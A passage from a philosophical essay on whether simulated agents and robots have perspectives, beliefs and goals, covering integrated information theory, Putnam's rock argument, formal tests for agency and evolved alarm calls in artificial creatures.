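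He and colleagues also found that integrated information can change abruptly. In one network, an arbitrarily small drop in a unit's reliability cut it from 1.13 bits to 0.33, while the full cause-effect structure hardly changed. This is a difficulty for anyone who uses integrated information to measure how much of a perspective a system has. It matters less if meaning depends on the cause-effect structure, as Albantakis holds.

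Defenders of IIT appeal to human experience to show that the difference matters. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, says that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that this check would be missing if a feedforward system replaced the brain. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that if a system could give the same reports without any experience, experience has no effect on reports under this theory, and people would have no reason to trust the reports on which IIT is based.

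The unfolding argument shows that the animats' behaviour can't support IIT, though it doesn't show that causal structure is irrelevant to meaning. Animats also give no reports for anyone to validate. The case for calling an animat an entity with a perspective therefore depends entirely on how well IIT explains human consciousness.

### The computer that runs the animats

A different objection follows from what IIT's own defenders say about computers. The animats' brains were simulated on an ordinary computer, which stored the states of their elements and calculated the next ones. Albantakis and Tononi hold that such a computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. They say the simulation has no causal structure of its own either, because it is virtual.

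Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) support this in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* by analysing a simple computer that simulates a small network of logic units. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes an example of this kind in which the original network has four gates and forms a single entity, while the computer that simulates it has 117 gates and, as a whole, zero integrated information. Some small groups of gates inside the computer have their own causal structures, but these would be the same whichever network it was simulating.

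By this standard, neither animat was an entity with a perspective. The researchers calculated Φ for a wiring diagram, and a physical circuit built to that diagram would have that value. Albantakis could accept this, since she holds in her essay that information must be physically present in a mechanism before it can be causally relevant. Her comparison would then be between two circuits that someone could build. But under the theory, whether agents that exist only as software on ordinary computers have a perspective does not depend on how their simulated brains are wired.

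Functionalists would reject the focus on hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes their view that what matters is whether the software reproduces the right causal organisation, even if it runs on a virtual machine. The simulated wiring does make a physical difference. If an engineer changes the stored bit for one hidden element of the integrated animat, the bit for the other can change at the next update. In a simulated network where B doesn't affect A, changing B's bit doesn't change A's next state. These dependencies between memory cells are real, although they run through a shared processor. IIT's defenders have to say that such indirect dependencies don't unite the cells into an entity, and their reasons again come from their theory of consciousness.

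Their position resembles Searle's, except that IIT specifies the causal powers that a conscious machine would need. Albantakis and Tononi say these powers don't have to be biological, and that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. If an engineer took a fox whose simulated brain has feedback and built that brain as a physical circuit, the fox's states might, on their theory, begin to mean something to it, even though it would make exactly the same moves as before.

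## What the physical facts settle about beliefs and goals

Functionalists and defenders of IIT disagree about whether a computer that simulates a brain has the causal organisation that a mind needs. Both assume there is a fact about which program the computer is running. The philosopher Hilary Putnam denied this in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that an ordinary rock runs every program. If he was right, a complete physical description of the computer behind the grid world does not settle whether it is running a chase program, let alone whether anything in the grid world wants to catch a rabbit.

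### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns automata, which are systems with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's physical state never exactly repeats, because its surroundings keep altering it slightly. We can call its states over six successive minutes s₁ to s₆, and define "A" as being in s₁, s₃ or s₅ and "B" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Under these definitions the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. We could choose other definitions under which it goes through any other sequence. For example, someone could match its states at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02 to the first three positions in the fox's chase and claim that the rock had computed the chase.

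Inputs and outputs limit this freedom, since redefining a rock's states can't make it print chess moves. But Putnam argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs runs every program that would produce those outputs from those inputs. If he is right, nothing that happens inside Block's lookup table could distinguish it from a machine that works out its replies.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program also determines what would have happened from other starting points. If the rabbit had started on the fox's left, the fox would have moved left. Putnam's definitions cover only the states the rock actually passed through, so they don't specify what would have happened from any other starting point.

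Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. A rock containing a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could still meet it. Each dial setting could stand for a different starting state, and each combination of setting and clock reading could stand for the state the automaton would have reached by then. He therefore also required each part of a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. In the grid world's computer, four memory cells hold the four position numbers. If an engineer changes the number in the cell for the rabbit's column, this may affect which number the cell for the fox's column holds after the next turn. A rock is very unlikely to have four regions that depend on one another in the same way.

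This is a good answer to Putnam about programs. On this view, it is a physical fact that the computer runs a routine that, given two pairs of numbers, closes the gap in the pair that is further apart. But that fact doesn't settle what the numbers are about or whether the routine involves any desire.

### Comparing devices with agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation directly lists what the system does in each situation. An "agent" explanation names a goal, works out the best actions for reaching it, and predicts that the system will mostly take them. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

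P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Each M is the probability that explanations of one kind give to the observed path, averaged over all the explanations of that kind.

The test case was a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device explanation can refer only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These combine into 24 contexts, and a fixed routine assigns one of the four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, possible routines. In an agent explanation, the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons.

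Suppose the triangle makes ten moves to the right, all with an empty cell in front and a last move to the right. Each move is the only best one for reaching the magenta balloon, and each takes the triangle away from the other three. The device explanations start with no preference among the four moves, so they give the first move a probability of 1/4. Each repetition then makes another one more likely, so the later moves get 2/5, 3/6 and so on, up to 10/13. The product is

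M_device = (3! × 10!) / 13! = 1/286 ≈ 0.0035

An agent explanation has to allow for mistakes, and at first the observer treats every error rate as equally likely. If the goal is the magenta balloon, the first move gets a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the tenth 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. The other three goals explain the path so badly that they add almost nothing to the average, so

M_agent ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 ≈ 0.023

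The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

This number depends on the path to the balloon. If the path is a corridor that turns a corner after five moves, the agent explanation does just as well as before. But the device explanations now require learning what the triangle does in three contexts, so their probability falls to 1/7,840, and the probability of an agent rises above 0.99. Bennett's unity condition would also favour the agent explanation, because the moves now have less in common except that they lead to the balloon.

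The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If there is always one best move towards each balloon, and the ten moves to the right lead away from all of them, the probability of an agent is about 0.0004. It rises again if the observer adds "reach the right-hand wall" to the list of goals. If the list contains 1,000 equally weighted goals and only one fits the path, the probability is about 0.025.

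Orseau and colleagues report how probable each kind of explanation made several longer paths. The odds below follow from their figures.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
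| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The random path is attributed to a device only because the observer has to choose between two explanations that both fit it poorly. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned back towards the green one. The agent explanation fit this path much better than the device explanation if it allowed the triangle to change goals, but worse if it didn't.

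A more general version replaces the short lists with every possible program and gives each one a weight of 2^−length, so each extra bit halves its weight. But a device program can itself contain a planner, since "work out the best move for winning at Go, then play it" is also a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The device description of an agent is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for computing time. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in agent explanations, so everything might then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the length penalty on goals. The observed system doesn't determine this correction, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

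### Beliefs that obey Bayes' rule

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether someone could consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. They do not compare predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the solver gets clues about the state of the world but can't observe it directly. The machine receives an input at each step, and its output depends only on its current internal state.

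The interpretation supplies the rest. It consists of a set of hidden states, a model of how they change and produce inputs, a reward for each action in each hidden state, and a map ψ. For each machine state m, the map gives a probability ψ(h|m) to each hidden state h. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

- **Beliefs update by Bayes' rule.** Suppose the machine outputs a in state m, and input i then takes it to state m′. Its new beliefs must be ψ(h′|m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h|m) / Σ_h,h″ κ(h″, i | h, a) ψ(h|m). Here κ is the model's probability that hidden state h and action a lead to hidden state h′ and input i.
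- **Actions are optimal.** The machine's output in state m must be the action that maximises expected reward, with later rewards discounted, for someone whose beliefs are ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo take their worked example from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and fixed formulas give the next m after an input of 1 or 2. They interpret m as the probability of the first of two hidden states.

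Suppose the first hidden state is that a pump is faulty and the second is that it is working. Output 1 runs the pump at full speed, which gains 4 if it is working and loses 4 if it is faulty. Output 2 runs it slowly, which gains 3 if it is working and nothing if it is faulty.

If m is 0.5, the machine outputs 2, and the model then gives a 0.45 chance of a fault at the next step. An input of 2 has a probability of 0.1 if there is a fault and 0.6 if there isn't. If the input is 2, Bayes' rule therefore gives the probability of a fault as

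(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12

The machine's formula also lowers m from 0.5 to 0.12. A second input of 2 lowers m to about 0.105, and the machine switches to full speed.

Such beliefs can be consistent and still false, because neither condition depends on the machine's actual surroundings. Suppose somebody has wired the sensor backwards, so that an input of 2 now usually comes from a faulty pump. After two such inputs, the machine will be in the state that means "probably no fault", and it will run the pump at full speed even though the pump is probably faulty. Its reasoning is correct given its model, but the model is wrong. This gives a clearer account of error than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, where the content of a state depends on what the state is actually correlated with.

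But the freedom that allows for error also makes it unclear what the beliefs are about. The equations would work equally well whether the first hidden state were rain or a rise in the price of tin. For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a machine together with an interpretation, so one machine could be part of many agents. The conditions also require exact Bayesian updating, so an animal that only roughly follows Bayes' rule would fail them.

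### An interpretation for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems an observer could treat as ideally rational based on their behaviour. The observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment and a definition of success for which no other behaviour would give a better chance of succeeding at least once. The system receives no signal when it succeeds. If the observer finds such an environment, they are permitted to treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed there.

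Every system passes this test. In an environment called "doom", success never comes, whatever a system does. All behaviour is equally good there, so a rock, a thermostat and a person are all ideally rational if they believe they are doomed.

A stricter test would require an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one, so that someone who knew the beliefs and goal could predict exactly what it would do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system passes this test if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random.

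One half of the proof shows that a system acting at random can't be the only optimal one. Such a system is equivalent to a mixture of other ways of behaving, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

The other half of the argument starts with any deterministic system and an environment that sends it random inputs. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success if all its earlier moves matched its actual behaviour. After one departure from that behaviour, it can no longer succeed. The actual system never departs, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that departed on its first move would succeed with probability 3/4, because it would get only the chance that comes with that move. One that departed on its second move would get two chances and succeed with probability 15/16. Any other behaviour also carries some risk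 of failure, so the original behaviour is the only optimal one.

On this interpretation, the fox closes the larger gap because it believes any other move would permanently ruin its chances. The interpretation is trivial, like the one that attributes to Dennett's lectern a desire to stay where it is.

Biehl and Virgo's conditions allow something similar, even though they apply to internal states. For any deterministic machine, we can posit a hidden world that is an exact copy of the machine. Each state of the machine then represents certainty that the copy is in the same state, and we can define the reward so that it favors whatever output the machine gives in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine updates its beliefs correctly and every action is optimal.

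The result challenges Orseau and colleagues' attempt to tell agents from devices, and McGregor and colleagues call it "in a sense" a no-go theorem. If every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal, finding such a goal is no evidence that the system is an agent. But *Agents and Devices* already grants that any system can be described as an agent or as a device. Its method gives different goals different weights, and the theorem shows that the distinction depends entirely on these weights, so they need to be justified.

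McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework still lacks a way to rank interpretations. They call this a "crucial missing component", since Dennett's point was that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution involves limits on memory and other resources, and one of their examples shows why such limits matter. A driver on a motorway with identical exits wants to take the second one but can't remember whether he has already passed any. If he always turns, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns, he misses them all. If he turns with probability p at each exit, his chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver with no memory. A ranking could perhaps favour interpretations on which a system does as well as its memory allows.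 But that would complicate the account of belief, because this driver can't update anything as he passes an exit.

Even a sensible goal can leave a system's beliefs unsettled. Suppose that only a system's first success counts. On the first step, it either succeeds and enters room X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. The system should choose B, because its choice matters only if it is in Y.

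One permissible interpretation is that the system now believes it is in Y, as if it knew that it had failed. Another is that it believes it is probably in X but that no further success is possible there. Both beliefs about its location lead to the same action. McGregor and colleagues prove that both ways of updating beliefs are available for any system that is optimal without resource limits.

### Simplicity and reversed goals

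The obvious way to rank interpretations is by simplicity. In the gridworld, a trivial goal has to specify the triangle's move in all 24 contexts. If an observer added one such goal for each possible routine and weighted them equally, each would get less than 10⁻¹⁴. "It wants the magenta balloon" is far shorter and predicts what the triangle will do if someone moves the balloon. Dennett's account of real patterns also supports the shorter interpretation, since a trivial one compresses nothing.

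Simplicity is less helpful when an interpretation can make up for a strange goal with strange beliefs or bad reasoning. A rabbit that runs from a fox might want to escape, or it might want to be caught and always choose the worst available way to bring this about. The second interpretation is only slightly longer, because reversing the goal and reversing the choice of action each take only a very short instruction. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of argument in 2018 to show that simplicity alone can't reveal the preferences of an agent that may be irrational.

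Biehl and Virgo's example shows how little separates the two. Their table for the pump problem lists the numbers as rewards, with the opposite signs from those given above, but the machine's rule is optimal only if the table's numbers are costs. If they are rewards, the machine acts so as to get as little reward as possible. Dennett, like Biehl and Virgo, rules out this reading by requiring the system to be rational. But that requirement is an additional rule for interpreting the system, and it does not follow from the physical facts.

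Simplicity also can't settle how specific a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that seems to be looking for cheese in a maze. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tester can separate some of these goals by replacing the cheese or putting it in another maze, but each condition added to the description creates another pair of goals to separate. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer will ever see, evidence can't change the observer's initial odds between them. For the fox, "catch the rabbit" and "reach the occupied square" are such a pair.

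Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen. They also describe cases where a behavioural measure goes wrong. For example, in a maze with no cheese, as in the doom environment, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching. They admit that the measure they criticise, by MacDermott and colleagues, gives a score of zero here. An observer can exclude this kind of interpretation by requiring that the system's choices affect whether it reaches the goal, although the environment that punishes any departure would still meet this requirement.

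Their conclusion is too strong. Somebody has to choose the model, as with Dennett's stances, but how well it predicts a given mouse's behavior is an objective fact. Two observers who disagree about whether the mouse wants cheese or mozzarella can agree that both hypotheses predict its path much better than "it wants to reach the north wall". Their argument does show that a high score for one goal is not evidence against every other goal, including some the tester never considered.

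### Looking inside the system

An observer might hope to choose between interpretations by examining the mechanism. This works fairly well for the fox with a stored copy of the rabbit's position. If an engineer changes the stored column from 6 to 12, the fox heads for column 12. If she changes it back, the fox turns round. This supports the interpretation that the cell holds the fox's belief about where the rabbit is. But nothing in the program corresponds to a belief that the fox will be doomed if it moves again.

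However, requiring a separate part for each belief would also rule out some interpretations that aren't trivial. Dennett allowed that a brain could conform to the rules of good reasoning without storing them, and the same may be true of some goals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which mouse brains encoded the animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A search for a stored picture of the goal would find nothing, even though the mouse was pursuing that goal.

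They also tried to identify the goals of artificial networks from their internal structure. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second program to work out from each network's raw connection strengths which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They suggest this is because many different sets of connection strengths can serve the same goal. But they concede that the second program may be at fault, and they tested only raw connection strengths. Anyone could try to tell the networks apart by checking how they classify examples from both tasks. The experiment shows that one way of looking for goals fails, but there could still be a fact about what each network was trained to do.

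Examining the internal mechanism doesn't necessarily exclude Block's lookup table either. The table's position records the whole conversation so far, and under Bayes' rule a reasoner's present beliefs depend only on its starting beliefs and what has happened since. If the table's replies were optimal for some set of beliefs and rewards, someone could map each position to the right beliefs, and the table would meet both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions. Chalmers's requirement about parts would do more to exclude it. A person can change their mind about one thing and keep most of their other beliefs, and we would expect different parts of the mechanism to reflect this, but the table only moves from one complete entry to another.

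Knowing the mechanism may also not be enough to tell what a goal is about. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its brain might contain a detector for yellow and nothing more specific. Whether the mouse is looking for cheese then depends on facts outside its head, such as what yellow things have been in its mazes. Philosophers who accept Putnam's argument about water would expect this.

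### How the system came to behave as it does

A system's history gives another reason to exclude trivial interpretations. The programmer's evolved foxes have their routine because earlier versions of it caught rabbits, not because those versions followed an exact sequence of moves. If the programmer swapped the effects of the "left" and "right" commands and ran the evolution again, the surviving foxes would probably issue different commands and still catch rabbits. We can predict this change by attributing to the foxes the goal of catching rabbits, but not by attributing to them the goal of making a particular sequence of moves.

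Zachary Kenton and colleagues build a test of this kind into their definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would have adapted its behaviour if its actions had influenced the world differently. Biehl and Virgo point out that this definition depends on how the system came about, while their own method uses only facts about the finished machine. Two machines with the same internal states and outputs must have the same permissible interpretations under Biehl and Virgo's definition, but Kenton and colleagues' definition might count only one of them as an agent.

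Sometimes two goals have always gone together in a system's behaviour, but its designer or environment rewarded only one of them. Causal history is then the best of the three ways to choose between them. For example, the mistyped program rewarded foxes for reaching the starting square. If they also ran into many rabbits there, we might pick the wrong goal by choosing the simplest one.

But an agent's history can also leave its beliefs and goals unsettled. If catching a rabbit and reaching an occupied square always went together while the foxes evolved, their history doesn't determine which of the two is their goal. The frog raises the same problem, and Millikan and Neander disagree about what it represents even when they agree about how it evolved. The handwritten fox has no history of selection, only a programmer's intentions.

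We also need to specify which physical facts we mean, because a complete description of an agent's present state leaves out its history. A theory on which goals depend on history can hold that the physical facts about the world settle an agent's goals, even though the facts about its present state don't.

### How the two levels are related

Beim Graben proposes a relation between physical and intentional descriptions that gives a place to such outside conditions. He distinguishes it from two more familiar ones:

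- In strong reduction, facts at the lower level are both necessary and sufficient for the higher-level description.
- In supervenience, as he uses the term, they are sufficient but not necessary, because different arrangements could produce the same result.
- In contextual emergence, they are necessary but not sufficient, and a context has to supply the rest.

His model is temperature. A gas consists of particles with positions and velocities, but the mechanics of the particles contains no concept of thermal equilibrium, the condition in which the gas has a definite temperature. To get from the mechanics to temperature, a physicist ignores most of the detail and treats all systems in equilibrium with one another as equivalent. The physicist chooses this grouping, but an arbitrary choice wouldn't work. The states have to be stable, meaning that they stay the same over time, survive small disturbances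 and keep no trace of how the gas started out.

Beim Graben argues that intentionality emerges in four steps of this kind. First, laws such as those of fluid flow emerge from the behaviour of particles. Second, lasting patterns such as the magnetic swimmers emerge under those laws. Third, some patterns appear to behave rationally because they dissipate energy along the best available paths. Fourth, intentional systems that remain stable when the conditions of observation change are true believers.

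The step from dissipating energy to rationality is the weakest, since a river also flows downhill by efficient routes and nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to it. The requirement of stability is more useful because it explains what is wrong with Putnam's definitions: a slight disturbance would put the rock into a state that they don't cover. But it doesn't rule out every trivial interpretation, since the one on which any departure means doom already covers every input that a system could receive.

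It is also unclear whether the context adds anything to the physical facts. If it includes the system's surroundings and the observer's purposes, a complete physical description of the world would presumably include these too. Contextual emergence would then show that intentional descriptions depend on more than the agent's own particles, which defenders of teleosemantics already believe, but not that these descriptions depend on anything beyond physics.

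In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (2020), Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley argue from physics to beliefs. We can often predict what a system will do from where it will end up. A marble released anywhere in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, and an evolved fox will usually end up on the rabbit's square. But causes act locally, so the fox can't respond to the rabbit's position until a signal from the rabbit reaches it, and it can head for the wrong square when the rabbit is behind a wall. An explanation of the fox's movements by their outcome must therefore include something that stands in for the rabbit's position and can be out of date.

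McGregor and Chrisley present this as a heuristic argument for properties that *resemble* beliefs and goals. The argument gives a reason to expect fallible, belief-like states in any world where causes act locally, including a simulated one. But it doesn't settle exactly what those states are about.

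## Whether predator and prey can be real for an artificial agent

If a simulated rabbit has a state that resembles a belief, that state might be about a predator, or just about an occupied square. Someone who says that the fox is a predator *for the rabbit* could be making any of three claims:

1. The chase is a regularity in the simulated world.
2. The rabbit has a state that tracks the fox as a predator.
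3. The fox matters to the rabbit.

The first could be true without the others. The third could be true without the second, since a rabbit that couldn't sense anything could still be in danger.

### What would support each claim

An observer could test for a chase by recording many games and pairing the fox's path from one game with the rabbit's path from another. If there is a chase, the rabbit's position should help her predict the fox's next move much better in the real pairs than in the mixed ones. She could also move the rabbit to the other side of the fox mid-game and see whether the fox turns round. The handwritten fox would pass both tests, but passing them doesn't show that either animal has a mind.

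The rabbit's routine reads the fox's position, so the rabbit tracks the fox. Tracking it *as a predator* requires more. Suppose the programmer adds a harmless sheep that wanders around, a wolf that catches rabbits, and a muzzled fox that can land on a rabbit without deleting it. A rabbit that runs from all of them is tracking moving things, while one that runs from the wolf and the ordinary fox, ignores the sheep, and gradually stops running from the muzzled fox is tracking something much closer to predators. Because the simulation deletes any rabbit that is caught, the rabbit would have to inherit its response to wolves or learn it from what happens to other rabbits. The evidence would be stronger if one internal state occurred near both wolves and foxes and led to different behaviour in different places, such as running in the open and keeping still in long grass.

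Evidence that the fox matters to the rabbit must concern more than the rabbit's information. It might show that capture would destroy something the rabbit keeps going by its own activity, or that the rabbit judges its situation by a standard of its own. According to *From Artificial Life to Semiotic Agent Models*, David Ackley and Michael Littman built agents with such a standard in 1991. Their world contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had one network, fixed from birth, that rated how good its situation was, and another that chose its moves. If the rating rose after a move, learning adjusted the second network to favour similar moves. Agents needed enough energy to reproduce and died if their energy ran too low, but no score determined which ones reproduced.

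An agent that inherited a high rating for being near predators would learn to approach them and would probably die young. So the rating is the agent's own in the sense that it directs the agent's learning, but it can also be bad for the agent. An inherited rating is better evidence that predators matter to the agent than a fixed habit of running away, because it can explain why the agent would learn new ways to avoid them. But the rating is still a number that changes other numbers, and this won't be enough for anyone who thinks that things matter only to a system that maintains itself, or only to one that feels something.

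### A predator is always a predator of something

A ladybird is a predator of aphids and may be prey for a bird. Nobody could discover either fact by examining the ladybird alone, because "predator" and "prey" describe relations, as "parent" and "north of" do. A relation can hold without an observer, as Edinburgh would be north of London even if nobody had drawn a map, so the relational meaning of "predator" doesn't imply that predators depend on an observer.

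The same is true on the grid. The fox's routine closes the larger gap between two positions, and a simulated duckling could follow its mother with the same code. The fox is dangerous because a separate rule deletes the rabbit when the fox lands on it. If the programmer changed that rule to delete the fox instead, neither animal's routine would change, but the fox would be moving toward its own deletion and the rabbit would be running from something harmless.

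The facts that make the fox dangerous include its routine, the rabbit's speed and the rules of their world. These are facts about the simulation and would be the same if nobody were watching. So finding nothing in the fox's code that amounts to being a predator doesn't show that the predator is an illusion, because that code contains only some of these facts.

### The world as it is for a tick

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it is for a particular animal, made up of what the animal can perceive and what it can do. His best-known example is the tick, which hangs from a branch until a mammal passes underneath:

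- Butyric acid from the mammal's skin makes the tick let go.
- The touch of hair makes it crawl about until it finds skin.
- The warmth of the skin makes it bore in and drink.

The mammal gives off hundreds of other stimuli that play no part in the tick's world. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, point out that the mammal need not exist for the tick as a single thing, and may be three different things in turn. The tick therefore finds its prey without any single state that is about prey. If that is enough for an animal, it would be unfair to require a simulated rabbit to have a concept of "fox".

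Ziemke and Sharkey then ask whether robots can have an Umwelt, and begin with the case in favour. A wheeled robot might detect solid objects by infrared light and learn not to bump into them. Walls and boxes would then mean "obstacle" to it, while the pictures on the walls would not be part of its world. The meaning of an object can also vary with the robot's state. In one of Ziemke's experiments, a robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. It could sense the boundary only while crossing it, so its response to an object depended on an internal state left over from the last crossing. In another experiment, by Phil Husbands and colleagues, robots evolved to approach a white triangle and avoid rectangles, often using only two pixels of the camera's image, without anyone specifying which two.

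Uexküll thought machines merely follow the rules people build into them. He contrasted a watch, which someone assembles from finished parts, with a newt, which grows outwards from a single cell. Ziemke and Sharkey reply that robots which learn and evolve fit this description less well, because their responses depend on their own history and because their designers often can't interpret the signals inside them.

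Nevertheless, Ziemke and Sharkey conclude that what robots do has no meaning for the robots themselves. Their main example is a robot that moves towards the song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. The female is looking for a mate and the robot isn't, so they say that only an observer finds meaning in what the robot does. The robot has no "life-task" of its own. It takes in nothing from its surroundings to maintain itself, and its designer decides whether it has succeeded.

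The cricket example doesn't fit Ziemke and Sharkey's explanation very well. A cricket that never finds a mate may live as long as one that does, so self-maintenance can't be what makes the song matter to her. They say that her behaviour has meaning for the cricket "or its species", because it serves her life-task. But if serving the species is enough, the standard comes from natural selection, and robots that evolved under a score have a history of selection too. To exclude them, one would have to show that selection by a score is the wrong kind, which defenders of teleosemantics and their critics already dispute.

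### Creatures that came to give alarm calls

Grim, Kokalis and colleagues (2004), in *Making Meaning Happen*, simulated 4,096 stationary creatures on a 64-by-64 grid whose opposite edges joined. Food sources and predators drifted among them at random. In each round a creature could open its mouth or hide, and it could make either of two sounds, which only it and its eight neighbours could hear. It gained a point if food landed on it while its mouth was open and lost a point if a predator landed on it while it wasn't hiding. The creatures could detect only that they had fed, that something had hurt them, or that a sound had come from nearby.

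The researchers gave the sounds no meaning. In the simplest version, a creature's strategy had four parts: which sound, if any, to make when it fed and when it was hurt, and what to do when it heard each of the two sounds. Each part had three options, so there were 3⁴ = 81 strategies. Grim and colleagues call two of these "perfect communicators". Both make one sound when they feed and open their mouths when they hear it, and make the other sound when they are hurt and hide when they hear it. They differ only in which sound they use for feeding and which for being hurt.

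After every 100 rounds, each creature compared its score with its neighbours' scores. If a neighbour had done better, the creature changed its strategy to be more like that of its best neighbour. The researchers tried several ways of making this change:

| Method of change | Possible strategies | Food sources and predators | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the best neighbour's strategy | 81 | 50 and 100 | The two perfect communicators took over the grid |
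| Mixing the two strategies | 729 | 75 and 150 | One perfect communicator took over, after 995 generations in one run and 2,677 in another |
| Partly training a simple neural network on the neighbour's behaviour | 38,416 | 100 and 200 | The perfect communicators spread over 300 generations |
| The same, with a more complex network | 65,536 | 100 and 200 | The perfect communicators spread over 300 generations |

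The runs with 729 strategies began with only 18 of them, which the researchers had chosen to exclude anything close to a perfect communicator. Creatures never earned points for communicating, and in all but the simplest versions each sound they made slightly lowered their score. Calling spread even though a call mostly helps the caller's neighbours. Grim and colleagues think it was crucial that creatures always changed to be more like successful neighbours. A creature surrounded by others like itself receives help as well as giving it.

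The food call worked better than the alarm. When a creature fed and called, its neighbours opened their mouths, one of them caught the food in the next round and called in turn, and so on. When a creature was hurt by a predator and called, its neighbours hid, so in the next round the predator hurt nobody and nobody called. In the round after that, the predator found an unwarned victim. Because the alarm protected creatures only every other round, the researchers used twice as many predators as food sources.

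### Whether the alarm means "predator", "hide" or "harm"

The creatures made the alarm sound when something hurt them, but stayed silent if a predator landed on them while they were hiding. So the sound correlated more closely with harm than with the presence of a predator. Grim and colleagues mention that they also tried creatures that called whenever a predator was present, whether or not it hurt them. That call would be a better candidate for meaning "predator".

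But hiding is worthwhile because a predator is nearby. In the versions with neural networks, 200 predators wandered over 4,096 squares, so a predator would land on a given creature in just under 5% of rounds. A creature lost 0.05 points by hiding, slightly more than hiding would save on average. But if a predator has just hurt a neighbour and is equally likely to move to any of the eight surrounding squares, it has a 1/8 chance of landing on each one, so hiding there saves an average of 0.125 points. The neighbour's injury matters to this calculation only as a sign of where the predator is.

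On Millikan's theory, the sound means that a predator is near, because hiding helped when one was. If Neander's rule extends to signals like this one, the sound means that something has hurt the caller, because the mechanism that produces it could respond only to that. The two theories disagree about the frog in the same way.

An experimenter could separate harm from predators by adding lightning, which takes a point from a creature but never moves to the next square. The creatures would call when lightning struck, and their neighbours would hide needlessly. On Millikan's theory the call would be a false alarm, while on Neander's rule it would be a true report of an injury. The creatures' behaviour at the time wouldn't settle which is right. But if the experimenter then removed the predators and kept the lightning, calling and hiding would use up points without any benefit, and should gradually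 disappear. That would confirm that the creatures have the alarm because of predators.

We would need a different change to tell whether the alarm means "there is a predator" or "hide", because hiding is these creatures' only useful response to a predator. Suppose some creatures had armour and did better to keep feeding. If they came to ignore the alarm while the others still hid, the sound would work more like information, which each hearer uses in its own way, than like an order. If the creatures instead came to use one sound for predators and for hailstorms, both of which call for hiding, "hide" would be the better translation.

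These tests would show what the sound comes to mean in a richer world. Grim and colleagues hold that in the original world there is no reason to prefer "There's food here" to "Open your mouth" as a translation of the feeding call, and that looking more closely would not reveal one. Networks that behave identically can have quite different connection strengths, so the creatures need not share anything internal that corresponds to the sound. This seems right about those two translations, but some translations are still better than others. Where two communities meet, one side's feeding call can be the other side's alarm, and a creature that hears it may open its mouth just as a predator arrives. Anyone who translated both calls as "food" couldn't explain the mistake.

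"Predator" also overstates what hurts these creatures, because the thing doesn't look for them, follow them or gain anything by hitting them. Drifting pieces of burning wreckage would affect them the same way, so the alarm is at most about a moving hazard.

### Robots that evolved to chase and escape

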